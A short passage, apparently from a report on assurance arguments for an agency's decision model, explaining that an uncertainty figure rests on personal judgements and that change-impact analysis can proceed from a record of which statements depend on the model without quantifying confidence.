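Most of that figure comes from doubt about the argument. The calculation is cautious, but its inputs are still personal judgements, such as how likely the test claims are to resemble real ones. The objection is therefore valid for any precise overall score. It is much weaker for change-impact analysis, because the agency can decide what to retest from a record of which statements depend on the deciding model, without quantifying its confidence in any of them.
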